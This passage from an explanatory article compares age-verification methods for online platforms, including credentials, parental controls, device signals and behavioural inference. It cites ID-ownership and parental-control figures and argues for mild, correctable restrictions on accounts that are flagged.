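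Credentials don't help people who lack the documents to prove their age. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 per cent of American adults and 60 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Most of those teenagers would be too young for a service with an age limit of 18, but if the limit were 16, many 16- and 17-year-olds could be shut out of services they are entitled to use.

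Lueks and colleagues rank parental controls on the child's own device first, other device-based checks second and credentials third, and they don't rank inference. Parental controls keep the data within the family, but they protect only children whose parents set them up, and one survey found that just 47 per cent of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. The best argument for keeping some inference by the platform is that it doesn't depend on a parent, and the children whose parents are least attentive may need protection most.

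Platforms could combine these methods by making every account private at first, with notifications muted at night, and using the phone's age signal to decide most of the remaining cases. Inference could then flag accounts whose behaviour clearly contradicts that signal. Protecting minors is a fairly convincing reason for this kind of inference if the model uses only existing data and flagged users face mild restrictions and can correct mistakes quickly. It doesn't justify deleting an account based only on the model's estimate. For now, quick correction is often unavailable because flagged adults usually have to supply a selfie or an identity document, rather than a credential that proves only their age band.
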